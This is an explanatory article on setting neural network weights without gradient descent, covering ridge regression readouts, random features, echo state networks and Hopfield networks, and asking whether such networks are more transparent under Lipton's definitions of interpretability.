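# Could neural networks trained by formula instead of gradient descent be transparent by construction?

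## Setting weights without gradient descent, and what "transparent" means

A neural network is a mathematical function that combines many simple units. The connections between units have numbers called weights, which determine what the network computes. Networks of much the same shape can recognise handwritten digits or play a video game, depending on their weights. Almost all capable AI systems, including large language models, get their weights from gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error on a set of examples. Nobody chooses the weights individually, so there is no recorded reason for the value of any one of them.

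Instead of using gradient descent, people can calculate a network's weights with a formula, adjust them one connection at a time with a local rule, or compile a program into them. In 2026, language models also began writing weights directly. These methods could help AI safety because people might be able to inspect such a network before they rely on it. How justified that hope is depends partly on what "transparent" means, since the word has several meanings and a network can be transparent in one sense but not another.

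### A network with nine weights

Suppose a network should output 1 when exactly one of two switches is on, and 0 otherwise. Its inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are 1 for on and 0 for off. They feed two hidden units, so called because their values are neither input nor output, and the hidden units feed a single output. Units at the same stage form a layer, so this network has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. Without that last step, the whole network would compute a single weighted sum plus a constant, which cannot solve this task. Counting the constants, the network has nine weights to choose, three for each hidden unit and three for the output.

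A person can choose them by thinking:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-1),\qquad y=h_1-2h_2$$

The unit $h_1$ counts the switches that are on, and $h_2$ is 1 only when both are on. The output is $h_1 - 2h_2$, so when both switches are on, it is 2 − 2 = 0.

Gradient descent starts from random weights rather than from reasoning about switches. It runs the four possible inputs through the network and computes a loss, a single number for how wrong the outputs are, such as the sum of the squared errors. For each weight, it finds the slope of the loss, meaning how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Then it repeats. For example, a model with one weight predicts $wx$ with $w=0.5$, and for $x=2$ the right answer is 3. The prediction is 1 and the squared error is 4. The slope is $2x(wx-3)=-8$,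 so a step size of 0.1 raises $w$ to 1.3, the prediction becomes 2.6, and the squared error falls to 0.16. In a network with hidden layers, backpropagation finds the slope for every weight in one sweep by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output backwards. The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* writes the general case as $y=f(x;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and the goal of training is to find the $\theta$ that best approximates the function people want.

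The loss scores only the outputs, and this is where the trouble starts. A second solution also has zero loss:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_2-x_1),\qquad y=h_1+h_2$$

This one measures the difference between the switches rather than counting them. There are infinitely many other solutions, since doubling every weight into a hidden unit and halving the weight out of it leaves the output unchanged. Which solution training reaches depends on the random starting point, and nothing in the procedure favours round numbers or hidden units with a meaning. The counting and differencing networks give the same outputs on the four training examples, but if the switches are replaced with dimmers and both are set to half, the counting network outputs 1 and the differencing network outputs 0. A reader can see this difference in the weights.

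A person can read nine weights in a minute, but large networks are much harder to understand. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes ordinary networks in which each unit connects to thousands of others and most units seem to perform many distinct functions at once. It explains that the company designs the rules of training but not the behaviours that emerge. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made the same point by borrowing his co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that these systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei traces many of the risks of generative AI to this opacity.

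### Other ways to set the weights

The least radical alternative keeps the hidden layers fixed, often at random values, and fits only the readout, the final linear layer that turns features into an output. A feature is any quantity computed from the input that later layers use to compute their output, such as $h_1$ and $h_2$ above. The ridge regression formula gives the best readout weights without iterative search.

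Hebbian rules, which come from theories of learning in the brain, change a connection using only the activity of the two units it joins, with no error signal sent back from the output. Typically, the connection strengthens when both units are active together.

Compiled weights start from a program that somebody already understands. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues built in 2023, turns programs in a small language called RASP into weights for a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. People can also construct weights by hand. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) cites work on hand-made network layers that store facts.

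In the newest method, a language model writes the weights. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write small game-playing networks from scratch by reasoning about what each part should compute, and named the practice weight-space programming. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) examined Astra's network for the game Breakout and found that only 815 of its 20,486 weights were non-zero. Those had a median size of 10, and the largest reached 1,000. A network trained by gradient descent used nearly all of its weights, with a median size of 0.08 and none as large as 9. Astra was itself trained by gradient descent, so this method relies on an opaque system to produce a readable one.

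Finally, evolution strategies search for weights without gradients. As *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes them, they make many slightly altered copies of a network, test how well each one performs, and use the scores to update the weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used them to adjust every weight of language models with billions of weights, but only for fine-tuning, which adjusts a model after its main training. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that main training with this method needs very large populations of copies.

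Evolution strategies are a useful test of whether avoiding gradient descent makes a network more transparent. They don't use gradient descent, but they still choose weights because those weights score well, as gradient descent does. There is no obvious reason to expect the resulting network to be more readable than an ordinary one.

### Four questions to ask of a model

In policy writing, "transparency" usually means disclosure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for instance, uses the word for how much developers reveal about their data, models and evaluations. A company could reveal all of that without understanding how its model works.

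The standard reference for the technical meaning of transparency is Lipton (2016), *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Lipton complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the term. He distinguished transparency, meaning some understanding of how a model works, from explanations added afterwards, such as a sentence of justification or a heatmap over an image. (The statistician Cynthia Rudin argues for interpretable models partly because she distrusts such added explanations, as Guillaud (2026) reports in *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable*.) Lipton divided transparency into three kinds.

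Algorithmic transparency concerns whether people understand the training procedure and why it yields the weights it does. For linear models, they understand the shape of the loss and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton found no such understanding of deep learning, whose training procedures work well but aren't guaranteed in advance to work on a new problem.

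A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has a meaning that a person can state. For example, a node in a decision tree might correspond to "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Requiring meaningful inputs rules out some models with heavily engineered features. Lipton adds that a weight's meaning can be less stable than it looks. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

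Simulatability is transparency of the model as a whole. A model has it if a person can take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the output. "Reasonable" is vague, but Lipton thinks that, given the limits of human cognition, the vagueness spans only a few orders of magnitude. He concludes that a big enough linear model, rule list or decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

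Later writers have used the three terms differently. The widely used survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests them, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The switch network is a counterexample under Lipton's definitions. It is simulatable, since anyone can work through its nine weights by hand, but its training comes with no guarantee. If the random start leaves both hidden units at zero for all four inputs, every slope belonging to those units is also zero, and gradient descent never changes their weights. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) instead applies "algorithmic transparency" to models whose path from input to output is open to scrutiny. Almost any network with published weights would meet that standard. Lipton's definition is more useful for comparing training methods because it describes the training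 rather than the trained model.

A useful fourth question is whether a model can be formally verified, which does not depend on human understanding. Formal verification means proving that a model has a stated property on every input in a stated set. For example, the property might be that the output is 0 whenever the two dimmers are at the same level. For the differencing network the proof is one line, since equal inputs make both differences zero. The counting network does not have this property, as the half-and-half setting shows, even though it passes all four of its tests. A computer can often do this kind of checking on a model that no person can read, but somebody has to write the property down first.

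### Two linear models

Consider a model that predicts how long a delivery round takes as 3 minutes per kilometre plus 5 minutes per stop. Its two weights were fitted by least squares to records of past rounds, and it passes every test of transparency. A formula gives the weights that minimise the squared error, and they are unique unless distance and stops are in the same proportion in every record. Each weight has a meaning, in minutes per kilometre or minutes per stop. Anyone can work out that a round of 10 kilometres and 4 stops should take 30 + 20 = 50 minutes. We can also prove limits on the predictions. A linear function on a rectangle of inputs is greatest at a corner, so for rounds of up to 20 kilometres and 10 stops the prediction never exceeds 110 minutes.

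We can also fit the same records with a million random features. Each feature is a random multiple of the distance plus a random multiple of the stops plus a random constant, with negative results set to zero. We draw the random numbers once and then keep them fixed. Training sets one weight per feature, and the model is still linear in those weights, so ridge regression can solve for all million of them.

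It is as algorithmically transparent as before. The penalty on large weights guarantees exactly one best solution, even though there are far more weights than delivery records, and each weight's value follows from a textbook formula.

The model is no longer decomposable. A person can write out feature number 417,203, perhaps as the positive part of (0.31 × distance − 1.12 × stops + 0.4), but it does not correspond to anything about deliveries. Its weight also means little, because it depends on what the other 999,999 features contribute. KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) warned that even in ordinary linear models with many overlapping features, a feature that ought to count in favour of an outcome can end up with a negative weight. Here, drawing a new set of random numbers would change every weight in the model but barely change its predictions.

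Simulatability has gone too. One prediction takes about three million multiplications, and at one a second that is roughly five weeks without sleep.

Verification falls somewhere in between. Adding up the largest possible contribution from each feature gives a guaranteed upper bound, but probably one far too high to be useful, because it ignores how positive and negative weights cancel. An exact answer is harder to get. Each feature switches on along a line in the plane whose axes are distance and stops, and a million lines can cut that plane into about half a trillion pieces, each with a different linear formula. A computer could conceivably check them all. With ten inputs instead of two, there could be around $10^{53}$ pieces, too many to check one by one, so a verifier has to find a way to rule out most of them together.

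So a formula for the weights guarantees only one kind of transparency. Lipton made much the same point about linear models, which keep their algorithmic transparency but lose simulatability when they have many features and decomposability when their features are heavily engineered.

### The method or the function?

All the methods raise the same disputed question of whether opacity comes from how the weights are found or from the complexity of the function they compute. If the search causes it, replacing gradient descent could give systems that are both capable and readable. If the function's complexity causes it, a formula, a compiler or an AI author would produce something just as hard to read once the task became hard enough.

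The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn took the second view in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), against Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who had suggested looking for a more intelligible kind of system. The essay argues that a model that predicts all human text has to represent much of what humans write about, and that those representations will be hard to understand in any form. It predicts that any machine-learning model that matches transformers at predicting text will at first be very hard to interpret. A year earlier, John Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* had argued that the supposedly clear alternatives are no clearer than deep learning.

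Gradient descent can produce networks that are partly understandable. OpenAI used it to train language models while forcing the vast majority of the weights to be zero, and for some simple behaviours found small circuits that a person can follow. One of them closes a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The paper on this work, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), reports that making the weights sparser makes the models more interpretable but loses some capability, that larger models improve this trade-off, and that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains a challenge.

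The AI-written networks are strikingly easy to read, and their weights were set without gradient descent, but they mostly do jobs for which short programs exist. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) calls its own examples "programs in network form". It also reports rebuilding 21 language-task models written by another group's AI and finding that 99% of the weights were exactly zero and 95% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. The method may have made these networks readable, but it's also possible that they are readable because their functions are simple, and that gradient descent would have produced less readable networks for the same functions.

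The million-feature delivery model suggests that the choice may not be clear-cut. Its weights were set without a search, and if real rounds do take about 3 minutes a kilometre and 5 minutes a stop, it computes nearly the same simple function as the two-weight model. Its weights are still unreadable because nobody chose its features for their meaning. For linear models, the search hardly matters anyway, because gradient descent with a small enough step ends up at the same weights as the formula when the features and penalty are the same.

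A useful comparison therefore has to either change only how the weights were found, keeping the function and the level of performance the same, or keep the method the same and apply it to harder and harder functions. Comparing a compiled sorting program with a trained language model does neither, because both the method and the function differ.

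## Models that fit only their last layer by formula

The million-feature delivery model is one of many that use ridge regression to fit a readout to fixed features. The features can come from a random draw, a random network running over time, or a hand-written list of polynomial terms. The formula for the readout is essentially the same in every case.

### The ridge regression formula

Put the feature values in a table $\Phi$, with one row for each training example and one column for each feature, and put the right answers in a column $y$. If the readout weights are $w$, the predictions are $\Phi w$. Ridge regression picks the weights that minimise

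$$E(w)=\lVert \Phi w-y\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

which is the sum of the squared errors plus a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. A person chooses the positive number $\lambda$. At the lowest point of $E$ the slope is zero in every direction:

$$2\Phi^\top(\Phi w-y)+2\lambda w=0$$

Here $\Phi^\top$ is the table with its rows and columns swapped. Collecting the terms in $w$ gives

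$$w=(\Phi^\top\Phi+\lambda I)^{-1}\Phi^\top y$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The squared error never curves downwards and the penalty curves upwards in every direction, so $E$ is shaped like a bowl, which is why the delivery model had exactly one best solution. Without the penalty there might be many. For instance, if two columns of $\Phi$ were identical, the errors would depend only on the sum of their two weights, so any split of that sum would do equally well, whereas with the penalty the even split is best.

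Take three examples with feature rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), targets 1, 2 and 1, and $\lambda=1$. Then

$$\Phi^\top\Phi+I=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Phi^\top y=\begin{pmatrix}3\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

so the weights must satisfy $3w_1+w_2=3$ and $w_1+3w_2=3$. The solution is $w=(0.75,\,0.75)$. Weights of (1, 1) would hit all three targets exactly, but their penalty is 2, while the solution has a squared error of 0.375 and a penalty of 1.125, or 1.5 in total.

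Anyone who has the data can check these weights by putting them back into the equations. For example, 3 × 0.75 + 0.75 = 3. The check works just as well with a million weights, and it would reveal whether someone had altered the readout after training. A network with hidden layers has no equivalent check, because a zero slope in its loss shows only that training stopped at a flat point, which may not be the minimum.

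### Removing a training example

If we delete the third example, (0, 1) with target 1, and solve again, the equations become $3w_1+w_2=3$ and $w_1+2w_2=2$, and the weights become (0.8, 0.6). So the third example's exact effect on this model was to lower the first weight by 0.05 and raise the second by 0.15.

There is no need to go back to the other examples to work this out. The data enter the formula only through $\Phi^\top\Phi$ and $\Phi^\top y$, and both are sums with one contribution per example, so deleting an example means subtracting its contribution. We can even skip the second solve. Write $A$ for $\Phi^\top\Phi+\lambda I$ before the deletion, $\varphi$ for the deleted row (as a column) and $y_\varphi$ for its target. The new weights are

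$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\frac{A^{-1}\varphi\,(y_\varphi-\varphi^\top w)}{1-\varphi^\top A^{-1}\varphi}$$

In the example, $A^{-1}\varphi$ is (−1/8, 3/8), the model's error on the deleted example is 0.25 and the denominator is 5/8. The weights therefore change by (0.05, −0.15), as before.

This matters in practice because privacy law can require a company to remove a person's data from a trained model, and because engineers may want to remove an example later found to be poisoned. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (Tavory, Gade and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual obstacle as entanglement, meaning that standard training mixes all the examples into shared weights, so the general remedy is to retrain. The standard exact method, SISA, reduces the retraining by splitting the data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only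 one of them.

Training examples can be removed from a ridge readout by subtracting their contribution to the fit. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (Quan, Wu and Montana, 2026) tested this on readouts fitted to the features of large pretrained networks. On four image and text datasets, the readout after deletions matched one refitted from scratch to within about one part in a billion. The remaining difference is rounding error, which can build up when the shortcut formula for updating the readout is applied repeatedly, so the paper recommends going back to a full solve if the calculation becomes numerically unstable.

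Fanì and Ersoy (2026) applied the method to language models in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*. They merged models that had specialised in different subjects into one. The merged model needs routers, small linear layers that send each piece of text to a suitable specialist, and they solved for these by ridge regression in models with 115 million to 9 billion weights. They can later subtract one specialist's contribution as if it had never been there. But the specialists themselves were trained by gradient descent, as were the pretrained networks that Quan and colleagues used.

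The main limit on exact deletion is that it covers only the readout. If the deleted example also helped to shape the features, its influence on them remains. Quan and colleagues say that their method does not remove information stored inside the pretrained network. Tavory and colleagues faced a similar problem with their own model, which sorts inputs into bins and stores running totals of the prediction errors in each bin. If all the inputs helped to place the bins, subtracting from the totals removes a deleted example's label but leaves a trace of its input. To remove both, they place the bins using a small random sample, typically 1% of the data or less, and rebuild the model whenever someone asks to delete an example from that sample.

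Random features avoid the problem because they are made without the training examples. Subtracting an example therefore removes all of its influence, except any small effect it had on the choice of settings such as $\lambda$.

### Random features and kernels

It may seem odd that features drawn at random, with no regard for the task, are any use. The best explanation comes from kernels. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The popular Gaussian kernel, $k(x,x')=e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2}$, is 1 when the inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Kernel ridge regression predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the $n$ training examples:

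$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i)$$

A formula also gives the weights $\alpha_i$, but it uses a table of the similarity between every pair of examples. For half a million examples, the table would have about 250 billion entries.

In 2007, Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, found a way round this. Draw a random direction $\omega$ from a bell-shaped distribution and make two features from it, $\cos(\omega\cdot x)$ and $\sin(\omega\cdot x)$. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, multiply the matching features together and add:

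$$\cos(\omega\cdot x)\cos(\omega\cdot x')+\sin(\omega\cdot x)\sin(\omega\cdot x')=\cos(\omega\cdot(x-x'))$$

For any one $\omega$, the right-hand side measures similarity poorly, because a wave repeatedly returns to the same height. But averaged over all possible $\omega$, it is exactly the Gaussian kernel. The average of these terms over $D$ random directions therefore estimates the kernel, and ridge regression on the $2D$ features approximates kernel ridge regression without the enormous table. For a given pair of inputs, the chance of an error larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-D\varepsilon^2/2}$. With 1,000 directions, the chance of an error larger than 0.1 is less than 1.4%.

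The random version needs much less computation than the exact method when there are far fewer features than examples. Wang (2026) writes in *On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions* that the exact method takes around $n^3$ operations and the random version around $nM^2$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $M$ is the number of features. Wang also proves that, given enough features, the random version learns from data as quickly as any method could under broader conditions than earlier proofs covered. These include some cases where the true function lies outside the set that the kernel can represent exactly.

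On the Adult dataset, which has 32,000 examples, Rahimi and Recht's model had an error rate of 14.9% after 9 seconds of training, against 15.1% after 7 minutes for an exact kernel method. On Forest Cover, which has 522,000 examples, the wave features gave an error rate of 11.6%. A different kind of random feature, which records the cell of a randomly shifted grid that an input falls in, reduced it to 2.2%. This matched the exact method and took 25 minutes instead of 44 hours. Both readouts were optimal for their features, so a model with an optimal readout can still be bad if its features are unsuitable. There are also proved limits to what any fixed set of features can do.

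A single random wave means no more to a reader than a single feature of the delivery model did, but the kernel lets us say roughly what thousands of these waves do together. They compare a new input with the training examples and combine the results. This describes the method more than the particular function it learned, though. That function depends on the $\alpha_i$, and on Forest Cover there would be 522,000 of them.

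### The extreme learning machine

A separate literature covers nearly the same model under another name. In *Extreme learning machine*, Huang, Zhu and Siew (2006) draw the hidden weights at random and solve for the output weights, as in the delivery model, but they use least squares without a penalty. When several solutions fit equally well, they take the one with the smallest weights, which is also the solution ridge regression approaches as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. They reported training thousands of times faster than gradient descent.

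They also proved that, for smooth enough hidden units, a network with as many random units as training examples will almost surely fit every example exactly. The theorem holds for any targets, including shuffled labels, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the network has found a real pattern in the data.

Wang and Wan (2008), in *Comments on "The Extreme Learning Machine"*, objected that the idea was old and did not need a new name. Broomhead and Lowe had fixed the hidden units and solved for the output weights in 1988. In the 1990s Pao and colleagues had studied networks with random hidden layers, which differed from the extreme learning machine mainly in having direct connections from input to output. Huang replied that Lowe had randomised only the centres of the units, not their widths. The dispute hardly matters for transparency, since all these models combine hidden units that training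 never adjusts with output weights solved by formula.

### Echo state networks

The models so far treat each input separately. In speech or weather, the right output also depends on what came before. Jaeger (2001), in *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, added memory by drawing the features from a recurrent network, one whose units feed back into each other. At each time step the network updates its state:

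$$x(t)=\tanh\big(W\,x(t-1)+W_{\text{in}}\,u(t)\big)$$

Here $u(t)$ is the current input and $x(t)$ is the list of values of the $N$ units, which together are called the reservoir. The internal weights $W$ and input weights $W_{\text{in}}$ are random and stay fixed, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Each state $x(t)$ mixes the current input with the previous state, so it also depends on all earlier inputs.

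Training starts by running the reservoir on a training sequence and discarding the early states. Each remaining state becomes a row of $\Phi$, and linear regression, now usually with the ridge penalty, gives the readout. Jaeger's first demonstration used 100 units with 95% of the possible internal connections missing. The input was a sine wave, and the target was half its seventh power, a much spikier wave. Jaeger ran the network for 300 steps, discarded the first 100 and solved for 100 output weights. The mean squared error on new data was about $4\times10^{-15}$.

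Jaeger's *Adaptive Nonlinear System Identification with Echo State Networks* later described a version that updates the readout as data arrive, using an established algorithm for linear systems. *Harnessing nonlinearity* (Jaeger and Haas, 2004), which made the method well known, reported predicting a chaotic series 2,400 times more accurately than earlier techniques. Some researchers have since tried reservoirs as language models.

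Discarding the early states is safe only if the network's starting state stops affecting its later ones. Jaeger called this the echo state property, meaning that after a long enough input, the state depends only on the input history. For example, a single unit with an internal weight of 0.5 and no input, started at 1, goes to 0.46, 0.23 and 0.11. Started at −1, it goes through the same values with a minus sign, so the gap between the two runs soon vanishes. With an internal weight of 2, the unit settles near 0.96 or −0.96 depending on where it started, so two copies of the network could give different outputs for the same input forever.

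Two tests are easy to apply to a whole reservoir. If the most that $W$ can stretch any state in one step (its largest singular value) is below 1, every gap shrinks at every step and the property is certain to hold. If its long-run growth factor (the spectral radius) is above 1, the property fails whenever the input can be zero. When neither test settles the question, Jaeger had no condition that was both exact and easy to check, though a spectral radius below 1 was enough in all the experiments reported. The single unit with weight 2 regains the property if its inputs always lie between 3 and 4, because tanh is nearly flat there and shrinks differences. So unless the reservoir passes the first test, a guarantee about the network's memory requires some knowledge of its future inputs.

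The same shrinking that erases the starting point also erases old inputs. An input from 50 steps ago has been through $W$ 50 times, and if each pass keeps 90% of it, about half a percent is left. A bigger reservoir can hold more, up to a limit. Researchers usually measure this by feeding in a stream of independent random numbers and testing how well a linear readout can recover the number from one step ago, two steps ago, and so on. Each delay gets a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to at most $N$. Because the past inputs are unrelated, recovering each one perfectly uses up one independent direction in the state, and a state of $N$ numbers has at most $N$ independent directions.

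*The Reservoir Attention Network* (Leonhart, 2026) measured a total of 17.4 for one reservoir. That reservoir's readout recovered inputs almost perfectly up to about 12 steps back and moderately well up to about 18. Across 12 random draws, the total ranged from 17.4 to 20.7, and a low-compute measurement of the untrained reservoirs did not predict which would do best.

More memory therefore requires more units, and the number of internal connections grows with the square of the number of units. In *Frequency Domain Reservoir Computing*, Schertler, Ceni and colleagues (2026) reduce the resources these connections require by making each row of $W$ a shifted copy of the row above. They store $W$ in a form whose largest weight is the spectral radius, so anyone can read off one fact about the network's stability that normally takes a long calculation. The individual units still have no meaning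 that a person can state.

### Replacing the reservoir with named terms

If the random reservoir is the unreadable part, we could leave it out. In *Next Generation Reservoir Computing*, Gauthier, Bollt and colleagues (2021) build the features directly from recent measurements and their products, then solve for the readout with the usual ridge formula. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Reservoir Computing* (2026) explains that the delayed measurements are explicit features in this approach, whereas a reservoir holds information about time implicitly in its evolving state.

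Their main test was a simplified weather model that Edward Lorenz published in 1963:

$$\dot x=10(y-x),\qquad \dot y=x(28-z)-y,\qquad \dot z=xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z$$

The dots mean rates of change. The system is chaotic, so tiny differences grow quickly. The 28 features were a constant, the six values of $x$, $y$ and $z$ now and one step earlier, and the 21 different products of two of those values, including squares. Training used 400 time steps and took under 10 milliseconds. The forecasts were about as good as those of a well-tuned reservoir with hundreds or thousands of units.

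Every coefficient in this model belongs to a named term, such as $xy$, but a reader can only partly recover Lorenz's equations from the coefficients. The model predicts how much each variable changes over a step of 0.025 time units. If it matched the equations directly, the change in $x$ would be $0.25y-0.25x$ and the other 26 coefficients would be zero. In the fitted values that Gauthier and colleagues published, many of the substantial coefficients belong to terms that are not in the equations.

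They explain that the equations give the rate of change at an instant, while the model learns the change over a whole step. During the step $y$ changes too, at a rate that involves $xz$. Allowing for this to the next order adds about $-0.003xz$ to the change in $x$, which isn't negligible because $xz$ runs into the hundreds. It also moves the coefficient on $x$ from −0.25 to about −0.13. Someone who read that coefficient as the one in Lorenz's equation would be wrong by nearly half, even though the model would be right. The subtitle of *'Next Generation' Reservoir Computing* (2022) accurately calls the result an expression of dynamical equations "in time-stepping form".

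A second difficulty is that the value of $x$ now and its value one step ago are nearly equal, so they behave almost like the identical columns discussed earlier, and the penalty strongly affects how the weight is split between them. *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (2026) notes that polynomial terms built from the same delayed values generally depend on one another. Interpreting any one coefficient without looking at its neighbours is therefore risky.

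Named terms are more useful for building in a property from the start. Gauthier and colleagues also modelled an electronic circuit whose behaviour is symmetric, meaning that reversing the sign of every variable also reverses the motion. So they allowed only single values and products of three values, which change sign when all their inputs do. Any weighted sum of these terms has the same symmetry, so the model has it for every input and every set of weights, and nobody needs to check the 62 coefficients. It would be hard to get this guarantee from an ordinary random reservoir without designing the symmetry into it.

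However, *Hybridizing Traditional and Next-Generation Reservoir Computing* (2024) warns that performance can be poor when the list of terms lacks the system's true nonlinearity. Cubic terms still worked well for the circuit, even though its equations contain a hyperbolic sine, which is not a polynomial. The list also gets long. *Causal Local States* (2026) gives the number of products of order $p$ as $\binom{p+dk-1}{p}$ for $d$ variables at $k$ points in time. At two points in time, three variables have 21 products of order 2, while a hundred variables have 20,100 of order 2 and about 1.35 million of order 3. No person could follow a sum that long, even though each term would still have a name.

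Gauthier and colleagues rely on a proof that a reservoir with purely linear units and a polynomial readout is mathematically equivalent to a model built from delayed values and their products. The same function can therefore be written as a network of random connections or as a list of named terms, with the readout solved by the same kind of formula. In this case, some of the difference in readability comes from the choice of features, rather than from the search for weights or the complexity of the function.

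### What the formula does and does not explain

For fixed features, data and $\lambda$, the ridge equations give the same weights, up to rounding, regardless of the order of the examples. But people still have to choose $\lambda$, the scale of the random weights and, for a reservoir, the spectral radius and the number of units, usually by trying several values and keeping what works. Gauthier and colleagues complain that reservoirs have many such settings, that some random draws work poorly, and that there is little guidance for telling good draws from bad. Choosing these settings therefore brings back some of the trial and error that the formula removed, and the formula doesn't explain why the chosen values work.

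The algebra does offer one more kind of explanation. Every ridge prediction is a weighted sum of the training targets, and the weights in that sum are easy to compute. In the three-example model, the prediction for the row (1, 1) is

$$0.25\times1+0.5\times2+0.25\times1=1.5$$

so two thirds of it comes from the second example. An auditor could produce the same breakdown for a model with a million random features. It would show which training targets a prediction rests on, and by how much the prediction would change if one of them had been different. For a model trained on half a million examples the list would be long, but an auditor could sort it and start at the top.

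The auditor could not find out this way what rule the model follows. Jaeger's network, for example, turned a sine wave into half its seventh power almost perfectly, but none of its 100 units computes a seventh power. The readout may have combined them into something that does, or it may have learned only to reproduce this one waveform. Halving the height of the input wave would show which, since a true seventh power would then shrink by a factor of 128. We know exactly why each output weight has its value (together, the 100 weights minimise the squared error on 200 recorded states), but that doesn't tell us what will happen to the smaller wave. The practical way to find out is to run the network. In a polynomial model with a term for $u^7$, a reader could look for a coefficient of 0.5 on that term and zeros everywhere else.

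## Hidden layers built by formulas and local rules

Ridge regression sets the readout weights and leaves the features unchanged. To set the hidden layers as well, a method has to work without targets for them, because the training data give the right answer only for the output. Gradient descent does this by passing the error backwards from the output. A method that doesn't pass the error backwards can ignore it, as Hebbian rules do, or choose a target for each layer and solve for the weights that fit it.

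### The Hopfield network

John Hopfield described the best-known Hebbian network in 1982. It has no separate hidden layer or readout. Each of its $N$ units is either 1 or −1 and connects to every other unit, and a pattern is a list $\xi$ of $N$ such values. To store $P$ patterns, set the weights to

$$W=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\xi^{\mu}(\xi^{\mu})^{\top}$$

and then put zeros on the diagonal, so that no unit connects to itself.

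Take the single pattern (1, −1, 1, −1). Units 1 and 3 agree, as do units 2 and 4, so the weights between them are 1/4. Every other pair differs and gets a weight of −1/4. Now start the network from a damaged copy, (1, 1, 1, −1). Each unit adds up the values of the other three, multiplied by the weights, and takes the sign of the total:

$$h_1=-\tfrac14+\tfrac14+\tfrac14=\tfrac14,\qquad h_2=-\tfrac14-\tfrac14-\tfrac14=-\tfrac34$$

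$$h_3=\tfrac14-\tfrac14+\tfrac14=\tfrac14,\qquad h_4=-\tfrac14+\tfrac14-\tfrac14=-\tfrac14$$

The signs are (1, −1, 1, −1), so the network recovers the pattern in one step and then stays there. It would also stay at (−1, 1, −1, 1), which nobody stored. Researchers call such states spurious memories.

Each weight is exactly the number of stored patterns in which its two units agree, minus the number in which they differ, divided by $N$. Because $W$ is a sum over patterns, we can also delete a pattern exactly by subtracting its term, just as we can delete a training example exactly in ridge regression.

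Going from the weights back to the patterns is harder. Suppose we add a second pattern, (1, 1, −1, −1). Units 1 and 2 differ in the first pattern and agree in the second, so the weight between them becomes zero, the same as if we had stored nothing. Only two pairs keep a connection: units 1 and 4, and units 2 and 3, each with a weight of −1/2. In a network this small we can still work backwards, since the units in each pair must have opposite signs, which leaves only the two patterns and their opposites. But the damaged copy is now one unit away from both patterns, and the order in which the units update determines which pattern the network recovers.

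### How many patterns fit

Larger networks have the same interference. If the network starts exactly at a stored pattern, each unit's input is approximately its correct value, 1 or −1, plus a contribution from the other patterns. For random patterns, this contribution behaves like noise with a typical size of $\sqrt{P/N}$. A unit flips if the noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction. With $P=0.138N$, the typical size is 0.37, and about 0.36% of the units flip at the first step.

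Each wrong unit then disturbs all the others. The errors stay rare if there are few enough patterns, but with too many they multiply until the state barely resembles the pattern it started from. Hopfield put the limit at about $0.15N$ patterns, and Amit and colleagues later calculated $0.138N$, as *Attractor Metabolic Networks* recounts. A network of 1,000 units, which has 499,500 separate weights, therefore holds about 138 random patterns. *On the Maximum Storage Capacity of the Hopfield Model* calls this limit particularly frustrating for practical uses, because a network that makes few errors can store only a small number of patterns.

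The usual picture of the failure is a landscape where the height of each network state is its energy. The network moves downhill, and stored patterns lie at the bottoms of valleys. Blümel, Schneider and colleagues (2026) explain in *Redundancy maximization as a principle of associative memory learning in Hopfield networks* that beyond the storage limit, the valleys lie too close together and new ones can form between them, creating more spurious memories.

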